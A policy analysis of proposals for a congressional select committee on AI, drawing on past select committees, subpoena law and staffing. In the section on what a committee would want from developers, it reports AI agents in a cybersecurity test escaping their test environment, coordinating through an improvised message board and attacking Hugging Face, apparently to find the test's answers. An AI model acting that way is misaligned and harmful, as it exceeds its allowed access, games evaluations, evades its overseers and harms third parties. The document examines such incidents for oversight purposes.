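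Crisis and leadership explain much of the rest. After the September 11 attacks, members of both parties thought a bill creating a homeland security department was certain to become law. Congress had passed the PATRIOT Act in 24 days without a select committee. The Senate's Governmental Affairs Committee, an ordinary committee, had approved its own bill to create the department before President Bush proposed one. The House would probably have passed some version of the bill in 2002 without a select committee, perhaps several weeks later.

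Even a very fast House committee can shorten only part of the process. About four-fifths of the time between the energy committee's creation and Carter's signature came after the House had passed the bill. The share was almost as large for homeland security. The space bill moved quickly through both chambers. Each had created a committee, and both committees worked on the same presidential proposal.

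### Why the present chairs object

Senators began arguing over jurisdiction as soon as Hickenlooper proposed a select committee in November 2026. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, told the Associated Press that moving the issue "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted supporters to specify which topics the new committee would cover. Some other incoming chairs feared it would disrupt years of work.

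Cruz has a reasonable case, since setting up a new committee could delay bills already in progress. But the existing arrangement has not produced a law on frontier AI. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (29 September 2026) that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. The Commerce Committee also worked on the Senate's version of the limits on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from the budget bill.

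Wyden's request is easier to satisfy, because the House has defined a select committee's subject in several ways:

- The offshore committee received one numbered bill.
- The energy committee received a president's message and the bills that followed from it.
- The 2002 homeland security committee received anything the Speaker referred to it on creating the department.
- The 2003 committee could receive bills related to one existing law.

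Naming a bill would reassure the chairs most, since they could read it and see exactly what they were giving up. A resolution could name a new version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, and leave copyright, export controls and military AI with their current committees. But this would be less flexible if other bills were needed later. In 1977 the Banking Committee reported a separate bill on insulating homes, and in 2002 the House needed a second homeland security bill to get the Senate to act. Both times the Speaker could send the extra bill to the select committee because the founding resolution gave him some discretion.

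A resolution that gave the new committee jurisdiction over all of "artificial intelligence" would justify Wyden's concern. AI is part of so many products and services that the committee could claim a bill on Medicare payments or tax enforcement, which belong to the Finance Committee.

### Whether a deadline would satisfy them

The 1977 version of the deadline method largely addresses the fear of disruption. Each standing committee could submit the AI text it had already prepared, and the select committee could not rewrite it, so chairs would lose only the power to delay. O'Neill told members that he intended to "protect the prerogatives of the standing committees", and his procedure mostly did so.

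The 2002 version would confirm the chairs' fears, because they would have to work quickly and a small group of party leaders could then discard their work. It is faster, but it suits a bill whose main outlines the leaders have already settled. Members of Congress still disagree about basic questions in AI policy, including whether federal law should replace state law. A select committee that overruled the standing committees on those questions might lose their members' votes on the floor.

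Chairs also have reason to doubt that a temporary committee would stay temporary. The 2002 resolution stated that the select committee's work would not alter any standing committee's jurisdiction, but three weeks later, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 481* (2002), Jim Ryun, a Kansas Republican, called for a permanent committee. The House had one within three years. The space committees became permanent in less than six months. The energy committee ended as planned, but some members still wanted a permanent one, which 19 chairs opposed in 1980. A founding resolution could protect chairs somewhat by limiting the committee to one bill and ending it when that bill became law or failed.

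One limit of the deadline method for AI in 2027 is that it helps most when a bill goes to many committees. The FRONTIER Act went to only two in the House, so the Speaker could get most of the benefit by giving Energy and Commerce a deadline. A broader package would gain more. The 2025 bill to preempt state AI laws went to twelve committees, as many as the homeland security bill.

The deadline method is also limited because it is a House procedure, while the loudest objections come from senators. The Senate has no officer with the Speaker's power to divide a bill and set a deadline for each part. It could write a similar procedure into a resolution, but the chairs who object would have to let that resolution pass. Johnson dealt with this problem in 1958 by giving many such chairs seats on the special committee. An AI committee that included Wyden and the new Commerce chair would probably meet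 less resistance, though it might be slower to challenge what they had already written.

The House could start sooner. If it created a committee on 3 January 2027 and kept to the 1977 timetable, it would pass a bill around 19 April. Leaders would need a text ready within about two weeks of the committee's creation, as Carter did. Trahan's updated version of the FRONTIER Act is the most likely candidate, if its sponsors finish it in time.

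## Committees that could only study and recommend

If the existing chairs will not share their power over bills, supporters of an AI committee could settle for one that only studies the subject. Such a committee cannot report bills, but its members can draft and introduce them for the standing committees to consider. It can also hold hearings on subjects that fall under several standing committees, publish its findings, and keep working on an issue after other committees have moved on.

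Standing committees do not have to adopt a select committee's recommendations, and the Congressional Research Service warned in 2009 that they might oppose, weaken or ignore them. Congress has nevertheless used committees that could only study and recommend for climate change, the Year 2000 computer problem and competition with China. Members of all three have claimed to have helped pass laws.

### The climate committee, 2007–2011

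When Nancy Pelosi became Speaker in January 2007, she promised legislation on global warming by early July. The most important bills would go to the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose chair, the Michigan Democrat John Dingell, had long opposed stricter fuel economy standards for cars. On 18 January Pelosi announced a select committee on climate change. She stressed that it would have no power over bills, but Dingell still saw it as a way to bypass him and was ready to fight her on the House floor.

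They reached an agreement after about three weeks. Fox News reported these terms:

- The new committee could hold hearings and recommend legislation, but not approve it.
- It would expire at the end of that Congress.
- If it and a standing committee wanted the same witness, the standing committee would go first.
- It had to consult Pelosi's office before issuing a subpoena.

Henry Waxman, another committee chair who had objected, signed the letter accepting the deal. On 8 March the House created the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming. Ed Markey of Massachusetts, an ally of Pelosi, led it. The senior Republican was James Sensenbrenner of Wisconsin, an outspoken climate sceptic who was more cooperative than the committee's Democratic staff director had expected.

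The committee held 80 hearings and briefings between March 2007 and December 2010, according to *Pelosi's first band of climate 'misfits'* (Bravender, 2018). It had no hearing room of its own, so staff borrowed rooms from other committees, though never from Energy and Commerce. One former staff member thought the lack of formal responsibilities was an advantage, because the committee could hold "any hearing on any topic at any time".

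Former staff told Bravender that the select committee had been instrumental in winning the higher fuel economy standards in a 2007 energy law. Congress passed that law while Dingell was still chair, so pressure from outside his committee may have mattered. But the Senate had passed higher standards that June, and Pelosi was also pushing for them, so the select committee's influence is hard to separate from hers.

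The staff also claimed some credit for the climate bill of 2009, which would have limited the country's greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it 219–212 in June, but the Senate never voted on it. Rick Boucher, a senior Energy and Commerce Democrat who was central to writing the bill, said the work had come from his own committee and that he was "hard-pressed to identify anything" the select committee had accomplished.

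The dispute is difficult to settle because by 2009 Markey also chaired the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that handled the bill, which he sponsored with Waxman. The House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming said on its website that all its members also sat on committees that dealt with energy and climate bills. A member could learn about a subject in one committee and use that knowledge in another, and no one could say which committee deserved the credit.

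A change of chair at Energy and Commerce probably mattered more. In November 2008 House Democrats voted 137–122 to replace Dingell with Waxman. The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, argued that Pelosi had lost the fight over the select committee's powers but that Dingell later lost the bigger fight over the chairmanship. The timing supports this view, because the select committee had the same chair and powers before and after Waxman took over, but the House passed a comprehensive climate bill only afterwards. The comparison is imperfect, because Barack Obama had also become president and Democrats had gained seats.

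According to EESI, an environmental policy institute, some people thought Waxman's victory made the select committee unnecessary. Pelosi still kept it for a second term. It ended after Republicans won the House in 2010. Sensenbrenner wanted to keep it to investigate the Obama administration's climate policies, but his party's leaders refused.

### The Year 2000 committee, 1998–2000

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. Experts feared that banks, power grids and hospital equipment would fail at about the same time. Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican who chaired a Senate banking subcommittee, began hearings on the problem in July 1997. He could question financial regulators but had trouble reaching other industries, so he and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, asked the Senate's leaders for a committee with a broader scope.

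The Senate unanimously created its Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem on 2 April 1998, according to the committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The committee had four Republicans and three Democrats, and Nextgov's *Senate moves to form Year 2000 committee* (1998) reported a budget of $1 million to last until 29 February 2000. Because the committee could not report bills, Senate leaders chose members who also sat on committees that could, such as Judiciary and Armed Services. Republican and Democratic staff worked in the same office, alongside experts on loan from federal agencies.

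The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem held 35 hearings, taking one part of the economy at a time. The first covered electricity, and later ones covered banking, health care, telephones, food, emergency calls, chemical plants and schools. The committee also sent hundreds of letters asking companies and agencies about their preparations. Its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), argued that these letters helped turn the problem from a job for technicians into one for senior managers.

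Bennett wanted the committee to become the "repository of accurate information" on the subject. He first predicted significant problems but changed his forecast as more information came in. In the last months of 1999 he was telling audiences that the United States would probably have no serious trouble, and some listeners quoted his earlier speeches back to him. The new forecast was right about the United States, but the committee expected more trouble abroad than there was, partly because its information on other countries was poor.

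Two related laws passed while the committee existed. The first protected companies from some lawsuits if they shared information about the problem in good faith. Bennett introduced it on 30 July 1998 "by request", meaning that someone else had asked him to. The Judiciary Committee reported it on 17 September, and it became law on 19 October, 81 days after its introduction. In *Statement on Senate Action on Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Legislation*, Clinton (1998) said the bill built on a proposal his administration had sent to Congress in July. The committee's leaders gave the proposal a sponsor and bipartisan support, but the idea was not theirs alone. The second law, passed in July 1999, discouraged lawsuits over computer failures, and the committee credited Dodd with helping to pass it.

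Computers produced hundreds of errors in January 2000, but none caused serious disruption. The United States had spent about $100 billion on preparations, which the committee considered justified. Yet many countries that started late also avoided serious trouble. Late in 1999, testing suggested that about 0.001 percent of the chips built into equipment would fail, down from a forecast of 2 to 3 percent a year earlier. The committee attributed the good results abroad to latecomers learning from other countries' repairs and, in some cases, switching to manual operation. That is plausible, but a cheaper US effort might also have been enough.

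In *The Y2K Committee*, a speech to the Senate, Bennett (2000) compared his critics to a traveller who decides that his vaccinations were a waste because he never fell ill. The comparison is a good defence of the repairs but a weaker one of the committee, because other people were already working on the problem. *Year 2000 Problem* (Nunno, 1999) dates the first congressional hearing to April 1996, two years before the Senate created the special committee. A House subcommittee was grading federal agencies on their progress, and Clinton had set up a council to coordinate the work.

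The best evidence that the committee itself made a difference comes from the Defense Department, though the account is Bennett's own. He said the department compiled its first full list of its computer systems to answer the committee's inquiries. Officials could not repair systems they did not know they had, so the list was useful, and it required no new law.

The Senate's Y2K committee closed on schedule, which surprised people who had expected its chairman, Robert Bennett, to find a reason to keep it going. Closing it was easier because the problem had a fixed date, and by the end of February 2000 everyone could see that the danger had mostly passed. Congress will have no such date to help it decide when to close a committee on AI.

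### The China committee and the TikTok law

On 10 January 2023 the House voted 365–65 to create a select committee on competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. Among Democrats, 146 voted for it and 65 against, according to The Hill's *House easily passes resolution to create bipartisan China select committee*.

*H. Res. 11* (2023), the U.S. House resolution that created the committee, allowed it only to investigate and recommend policy. The committee had to send its recommendations to the relevant standing committees by the end of 2023, and any legislative proposal within 30 days of adopting it. The resolution did not require the standing committees to reply.

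The committee produced 150 recommendations in its first year, but Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reported that some standing committees were privately sceptical. Fourteen farm groups also signed a letter against a proposal to end China's normal trading status. A long list of recommendations, even one that both parties support, is therefore weak evidence of influence.

The TikTok law is the committee's best-known success. It required ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned the video app, to sell it or have it banned in the United States. US officials feared that China's government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The bill went from introduction to signature in seven weeks, but members had worked on it for about a year before that.

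| Dates | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to 5 March 2024 | Members and aides develop the bill in private | About a year |
| 5 to 7 March 2024 | Energy and Commerce takes up the bill and approves it 50–0 | 2 days |
| 7 to 13 March | The House passes it 352–65 | 6 days |
| 13 March to 20 April | Senators consider changes, and the House passes a revised version in a larger package | 38 days |
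| 20 to 24 April | The Senate passes the package 79–18, and President Biden signs it | 4 days |

According to The New York Times' *‘Thunder Run’* (2024), the effort began outside the select committee, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, met Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired Energy and Commerce. They talked to Republicans on several committees and decided by August 2023 to develop the bill through the select committee. Its chair, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then sought support from Democrats, the White House and the Justice Department. Justice Department officials advised them on wording that could survive a First Amendment challenge.

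This preparation explains much of the speed. By the time Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi announced the bill, they had about 50 supporters in the House, and the chair of the committee that would receive it had helped to start the project. They had also kept the draft secret so that TikTok could not lobby against it. TikTok complained about the secrecy and said the bill had been rushed through the House. The complaint is partly fair, since opponents had only two days between the bill's introduction and the committee vote.

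The RESTRICT Act had 26 Senate co-sponsors in 2023 but stalled after critics objected that it gave officials too much discretion, according to The Dispatch. The successful TikTok bill might have stalled too without the committee's work. Krishnamoorthi said that members had many approaches to TikTok and that the technical issues were complex. A committee with members from both parties was a useful place to settle on one approach. But the successful bill was also narrower, and that may have helped as much as the committee did.

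The select committee could not get the bill through the Senate. Speaker Mike Johnson did so by attaching it to a foreign aid package that many senators wanted to pass quickly. The House also gave ByteDance nine months to sell TikTok instead of six, as senators had requested. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcing it.

### The China committee's work on AI

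The House renewed the committee in 2025 under John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and AI became a large part of its work. Early that year it investigated DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and concluded that the company's chatbot was sending Americans' data to China. At a hearing in June, recorded in the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), members described three bills:

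- Moolenaar's Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, and would make companies tell the government when they found that chips had been diverted.
- The No Adversarial AI Act, which he and Krishnamoorthi introduced that day, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models.
- The AGI Safety Act, which Krishnamoorthi was still writing, would require AI that matches or exceeds human abilities to follow human values and the laws that apply to people.

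The hearing also covered dangers that had little to do with China. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, asked Congress to create a classified programme to test whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Three months later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill for a federal programme to assess advanced AI. The hearing may have helped build interest in the idea, but the timing alone does not show that it led to the bill.

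By late 2026 the committee was often working with standing committees. In November Moolenaar and the chairs of the Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees made a second request for Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to appear before Congress. Foreign Affairs handles export controls, so its chair could act on what they learned. Moolenaar also published a report on Chinese open-weight models with the chair of the Homeland Security Committee. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) version reports that American businesses already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

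The committee has sometimes seen results without a new law. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. Moolenaar welcomed the rule, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). His support does not prove that his committee caused it. Two days later the committee published an interview in which he was still urging Congress to pass export control legislation.

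Universities have also responded to investigations by the House Select Committee on China. In the committee's *Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Achievements in the 118th Congress*, Moolenaar claimed credit for decisions by Georgia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley to close joint institutes with Chinese universities. The claim is plausible because publicity can embarrass a university into changing its policy without any action by Congress. An AI committee could put similar pressure on a developer that had ignored a known risk, if the committee could find out about the risk.

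### What a complementary AI panel could do

In his letter, Hickenlooper suggested a panel that "could complement" the existing committees and keep a "constant spotlight" on AI. A committee without power over bills fits that description best, and Cruz and Wyden would have less reason to oppose it. But Dingell fought such a committee, even though it could not take bills from him, because he thought the Speaker would use it to bypass him. Hickenlooper would need to persuade the incoming chairs that Senate leaders would not use his panel to bypass them. Giving the chairs some of its seats might help.

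More attention to AI would probably achieve little by itself. Senators already hear a great deal about it, and their bills stalled in 2026 because they could not agree on a text or get a floor vote. The panel would add more if it gave senators information that no existing committee collects. Like the Year 2000 committee, it could report regularly on how AI is affecting banks, hospitals, the power grid and other parts of the economy. Its members would have to be willing, as Bennett was, to lower their estimates of the risk when the evidence improved, as well as raise them when it got worse.

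Information about AI may be harder to get. In the 1990s most companies wanted to repair their computers and could learn from each other's repairs, though Bennett's subcommittee found that many hesitated to disclose problems to investors. AI developers compete closely, and a company that finds a dangerous ability in its model has a strong commercial reason to keep quiet. A law that protected companies when they shared information might help, as one did in 1998. The mandatory incident reports in the FRONTIER Act would probably help more, because companies would have to report the worst cases.

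The panel could also draft legislation, as the China committee did for TikTok. That would work best if Schumer and the new Commerce chair asked for the draft and promised to act on it. The TikTok bill moved quickly because the majority leader and the responsible chair wanted it from the start. Without that support, an AI panel could spend two years on a bill that never got a markup. Drafting an AI bill in private would also be controversial, since critics have already attacked Schumer for holding his AI forums behind closed doors. The panel could reduce the controversy by holding public hearings first and publishing its draft before a standing committee took it up.

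Hickenlooper hoped the committee would help Democrats win trust on AI. That aim conflicts with the way Bennett and Dodd worked, since their staff avoided partisan disputes and both parties could use their committee's findings. If Republicans thought an AI panel was part of a Democratic campaign, they would have good reason to doubt its warnings, even correct ones.

Leaders might also use the panel as a substitute for passing a law. When Pelosi planned to revive the climate committee in 2018, Stephen Brown, a consultant who had been a House Democratic aide and an oil refining lobbyist, called the idea a "PR safety valve". He thought party leaders wanted to talk about climate change without voting on anything controversial. A Senate leader could similarly avoid a difficult vote on AI by creating a study committee and asking everyone to wait for its report.

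## Subpoenas, secrets and staff

The Year 2000 committee got much of its information by writing letters, but letters have worked less well with AI developers. In August 2026 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI models that had hacked other organisations during tests, and both companies left many of the questions unanswered. A committee with subpoena power could have ordered the companies to testify and hand over documents.

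### Who can compel a witness

A select committee can issue subpoenas only if its founding resolution allows it. Most House committees let the chair issue one without a vote. Many Senate committees require either a committee vote or the consent of the senior minority member. Minority members cannot call a hearing or compel a witness on their own, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. That is why Democrats had to ask Speaker Johnson to bring AI chief executives before the House.

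The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court accepted them in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), a case from the Teapot Dome scandal over government oil leases. The Court reasoned that Congress needs information to legislate and that "mere requests" often fail to produce it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's power to investigate covers confidential information, and Congress does not have to suspect wrongdoing to use it. In *Sinclair v. United States* (1929), the Court held that a witness cannot refuse to answer just because a related lawsuit is in progress. An inquiry must still serve a legislative purpose, and its questions must be relevant.

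Staff do much of the questioning in private. Each member usually gets about five minutes at a hearing, while a staff lawyer can question a witness for hours and go through documents line by line at a deposition, which is a private session under oath. In recent Congresses the House has let committee lawyers take depositions under subpoena. A Senate committee needs that authority in its own rules or founding resolution, so the drafters of a Senate AI committee should include it. Committees also hold transcribed interviews, which are voluntary and usually not under oath, though lying in one is a crime.

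A witness can refuse to answer under the Fifth Amendment if the answers might help convict them of a crime. If two-thirds of a committee vote to seek immunity for the witness, the committee gives the attorney general ten days' notice, and a federal court then orders the witness to testify. Prosecutors cannot use that testimony, or evidence derived from it, against the witness, which can ruin a later trial. Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified under immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced other witnesses. Companies do not have this Fifth Amendment right, so an AI developer could not use it to withhold its records.

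### Enforcing a subpoena

A committee cannot punish a witness who defies it. It has to ask the full House or Senate to find the person in contempt or to authorise a lawsuit.

| Route | Who decides | What happens to the witness | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent contempt | The House or Senate alone | The chamber holds its own trial and can detain the witness until they comply or the session ends | Potentially days or weeks, but neither chamber has used it since the 1930s |
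| Criminal contempt | The chamber votes, then the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute | A fine and up to a year in jail, even if the witness later complies | Nine months from the House vote to conviction for Steve Bannon, who defied the January 6 committee, and almost two more years before he entered prison |
| Civil lawsuit | The chamber votes, then a judge decides | A court order to comply, with penalties for further refusal | Under five months from the Senate vote to a court order against the head of Backpage; often years against federal officials |

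The Senate's dispute with Backpage, a classified advertising website, is a useful precedent for subpoenas to AI companies. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, for records on how the site checked advertisements for signs of sex trafficking. Ferrer refused, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to sue. A judge ordered him to comply that August, and the subcommittee published its report in January 2017. A similar fight with an AI company could take up more than half of a two-year Congress. By then the records would describe old models, though they could still show whether managers had ignored warnings.

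The criminal route has a different weakness in 2027, because the Justice Department answers to President Trump and could decline to prosecute an executive whom a Democratic House had cited for contempt. A civil suit avoids that problem when the witness works for a private company, but suits against the government itself are much slower. The House sued Attorney General Eric Holder in 2012 for records on a gun-trafficking operation, and the parties did not settle until 2019. An AI committee could face similar delays if the Commerce Department refused to hand over its files on AI testing.

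Garvey (2019), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, described several ways to speed up cases against federal officials. Congress could require courts to hear them sooner, create an independent office to prosecute contempt, or automatically cut an agency's funds when a chamber votes for contempt. Some of these ideas might be unconstitutional, and an AI committee could not adopt most of them by itself.

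### Protecting what a committee receives

Developers have some reason to fear leaks. The main federal law against revealing trade secrets applies to executive branch employees, and lawyers generally do not think it covers Congress. The Constitution also protects members from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing or on the floor. The rules of both chambers normally let every member see the records of their own chamber's committees. A House AI committee might therefore have to show a company's unpublished test results to any of the 435 representatives.

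Committees usually negotiate over this. They can hear testimony in closed session, read documents at the company's offices without taking copies, and remove technical details before publishing. A founding resolution could go further by limiting access to the committee's members and requiring a vote before any release. The committee should probably avoid collecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Investigators seldom need them, and anyone who stole them could run the model.

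Members of Congress can see classified material because of their office, but their staff need security clearances. The executive branch grants clearances after background checks that can take months. It also decides what is classified, so a committee that wants to publish classified findings usually has to bargain with the agencies it is investigating.

### The Watergate and Church committees

The Senate created the Watergate committee by 77 votes to none in February 1973. Its four Democrats and three Republicans investigated a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters and other abuses in the 1972 presidential campaign. John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, testified under immunity that Nixon had joined the cover-up. Staff made the crucial discovery in a private interview in July, when former White House aide Alexander Butterfield told them that Nixon secretly recorded his conversations.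 The committee sued for the tapes and lost, partly because the House impeachment inquiry already had some of them. A special prosecutor eventually obtained more through the Supreme Court.

The Watergate investigation also found that the White House had directed intelligence agencies to carry out questionable domestic operations. In December 1974 The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists for more than a decade. In January 1975 the Senate voted 82–4 to investigate, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, led the committee of six Democrats and five Republicans, and John Tower, a Texas Republican, was vice-chairman.

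Church and Tower met President Ford early on and got a promise that the White House would cooperate. Staff then identified programmes to study and asked the agencies for documents. Many arrived late, but some were extremely useful. The "Family Jewels", the CIA's own list of its misdeeds, gave investigators leads. The committee held most of its hearings in private to protect secret sources and methods. In the autumn of 1975 it held public hearings on a few well-chosen cases, including a CIA biological weapons programme.

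The Senate had given the committee a year, which it extended to 16 months. The committee had 150 staff at its peak, interviewed about 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents. It found that the National Security Agency had secretly monitored communications to and from the United States, and it documented a long FBI campaign to disrupt political groups, whose targets included Martin Luther King Jr. In its final report, the committee blamed no single party or president and made 96 recommendations.

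The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) credits Church with winning support from both parties for all 14 of the committee's reports. But two influential Republicans, Tower and Barry Goldwater, did not back the final report, according to *Church Committee Created*. Critics thought Church was using the investigation to prepare for the presidential campaign he announced in March 1976. The murder of a CIA officer in Greece in December 1975 had already drawn public attention away from the abuses.

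The results were unusually lasting. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* describes a 1956 debate in which the Senate voted 59 to 27 against a new committee to oversee the CIA. In May 1976, about three weeks after Church's final report, the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee. In 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required warrants from a special court for wiretaps in national security cases. Church's committee had supplied the evidence, but the law took more than two further years and the work of other committees.

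### The Pike Committee

The House investigated the same agencies with much less success. It first chose Lucien Nedzi, a Michigan Democrat, to lead the inquiry. Other Democrats revolted when they learned that the CIA had told him in 1973 about the Family Jewels. In July 1975 the House replaced his committee with a 13-member one under Otis Pike of New York and gave it until the end of January 1976 to finish.

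Pike refused to let the CIA set conditions on how his committee handled secrets, and said the committee could declassify documents on its own authority. *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA* (Haines, 1998) describes a young staff with little experience of Congress or intelligence work who sent impossible demands, including one for "any and all documents" on a set of covert operations, "today, if possible". Haines was the CIA's historian, and his account draws heavily on its officials. Committee members were also frustrated, because they thought the administration talked about cooperation while withholding what they needed.

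The conflict peaked in September, when Pike released part of a CIA assessment of the 1973 Middle East war. Officials objected that four words in it, "and greater communications security", revealed that the United States could monitor Egyptian communications. Although Henry Kissinger had already leaked similar information to two authors, Ford cut off the committee's access to classified documents. Two weeks later Pike accepted the president as the final judge of what the committee could release, and Ford restored access.

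They then disagreed about whether that deal covered the final report. The committee gave the CIA about a day to review 338 pages, made few of the changes the agency wanted, and voted along party lines to publish. On 29 January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to block publication until the president approved the text. The journalist Daniel Schorr gave a copy to The Village Voice, which printed it in February. House investigators never found out who had leaked it to him.

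Some of the suppressed findings were more favourable to the CIA than Pike had expected. The report concluded that the agency was not out of control and that presidents had ordered its most controversial operations, sometimes over its objections. It also found that intelligence spending was three or four times what Congress had been told. The fight over secrecy distracted from these findings, and the House did not create its own permanent intelligence committee until July 1977. An AI committee could avoid much of this trouble if, before its first document request, it agreed on who may see the records, how long a company has to review a draft, and who settles disputes about publication.

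### What a committee would want from AI developers

House Democrats have already written much of a select committee's first document request. On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar of Texas and 28 colleagues sent OpenAI 23 questions about the break-in at Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models had got out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's answers. The members asked for the logs, the instructions and scoring rules given to the models, any earlier warnings, and a count of similar incidents over the past year.

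OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It had published a technical report and let outside researchers, including METR, examine some of its records. But those researchers had six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to a second letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office. The agents had first breached OpenAI's controls on internet access on 26 May, a month before that period began. About 1,200 of them coordinated through an improvised message board, and some 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's security systems raised alarms twice before the attack, but the tests continued.

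Anthropic answered on time but also withheld its logs. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest of which went unnoticed for about three months. In a separate follow-up, Rep. Greg Casar's office asked which models and dates the review covered and whether Anthropic could rule out further incidents. The letters come from a critic of both companies, but they point to specific gaps that a committee could investigate.

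| Evidence | What the companies had left unclear | How a committee could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | How often models had left their test environments, and what happened to passwords and data they took | Subpoena the logs and read them in a secure room |
| Unreleased test results | The results of Anthropic's follow-up experiments | Subpoena the results and question the researchers |
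| Safety decisions | How dangerous OpenAI had judged the models to be, and whether it had the safeguards its own rules required | Subpoena emails and meeting records, then depose the managers |
| Whistleblower testimony | Who had warned the companies, and how managers responded | Subpoena current and former staff for private depositions |

A subpoena can reach only records and knowledge that already exist. If a company has never counted its incidents, a committee can obtain the logs and question the engineers, but it cannot order a new experiment. Casar also asked both companies to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again and to say whether they would keep pursuing self-improving AI before they had stronger safeguards. An executive would have to answer questions about those plans under oath, but Congress would have to pass a law to change them. A committee would also find it very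 hard to enforce a subpoena against a Chinese developer with no US office.

A subpoena can protect employees who want to talk. A confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from testifying to Congress, and it is harder for a company to punish someone for obeying a legal order than for volunteering. The issue became urgent in October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. A committee could question the researchers and their managers separately, then compare their accounts with the company's records.

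### The staff it would need

Anthropic's review covered more test runs than the number of documents Church's staff of up to 150 worked through in 16 months. An AI committee's staff could not read that many records by hand. They would need software, probably including AI, to find the important ones, and engineers to check the results. The outside researchers who used AI to analyze OpenAI's logs warned that they could not rule out errors in their analysis.

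A committee might start with a staff of about 40. A dozen lawyers and investigators could take depositions, and ten engineers could cover model training, safety testing and computer security. The rest would analyse documents, draft legislation, protect records and run the office. At $200,000 a person each year, including benefits, the staff would cost $16 million over a two-year Congress. The House's 2003 homeland security committee had a budget of roughly $20 million in today's money.

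Engineers would be the hardest to hire. Congress caps staff pay at a little over $200,000, and an experienced researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times as much. The committee could borrow specialists from the national laboratories or from CAISI, the federal AI testing office, as the Year 2000 committee borrowed agency experts. It could also recruit former employees of AI companies, much as the Church Committee hired former intelligence officers. These recruits would know which records to ask for, but some might own shares in a company under investigation or hope to work there again, so the committee would need strict rules on shareholdings and future employment.

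Most company records are not classified, so only some of the staff would need clearances, including anyone working on military AI, intelligence or the most dangerous cyber and biological tests. Hiring a few people who already had clearances would let that work start sooner.

### The investigations already planned for 2027

An AI committee would share the subject with other investigators. Hendrix and Jackson sort the technology investigations that lawmakers have promised into ten categories, including AI companies, data centres and chips. Nvidia is a prominent target. After the chipmaker reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said Nvidia's leaders still owed Congress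 answers about export controls. Her colleague Andy Kim wanted sworn testimony from Huang and two cabinet secretaries.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, prepared for the change of control by ordering more than 30 companies, people and agencies to preserve their records. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026) lists a rare-earth mining company and two climate scientists among the recipients. The letters are therefore better evidence that the committee will investigate aggressively than that it will focus on AI. Even before the election, companies expected such inquiries, and in June the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised those likely to face scrutiny to prepare well before January.

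The Hugging Face break-in shows how easily these efforts can overlap. On 3 August the Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Casar's group wrote a week later. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026) announced another request on 9 September. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described the senators' requests as separate. One committee with technical staff could have asked a fuller set of questions once and pressed for the missing answers.

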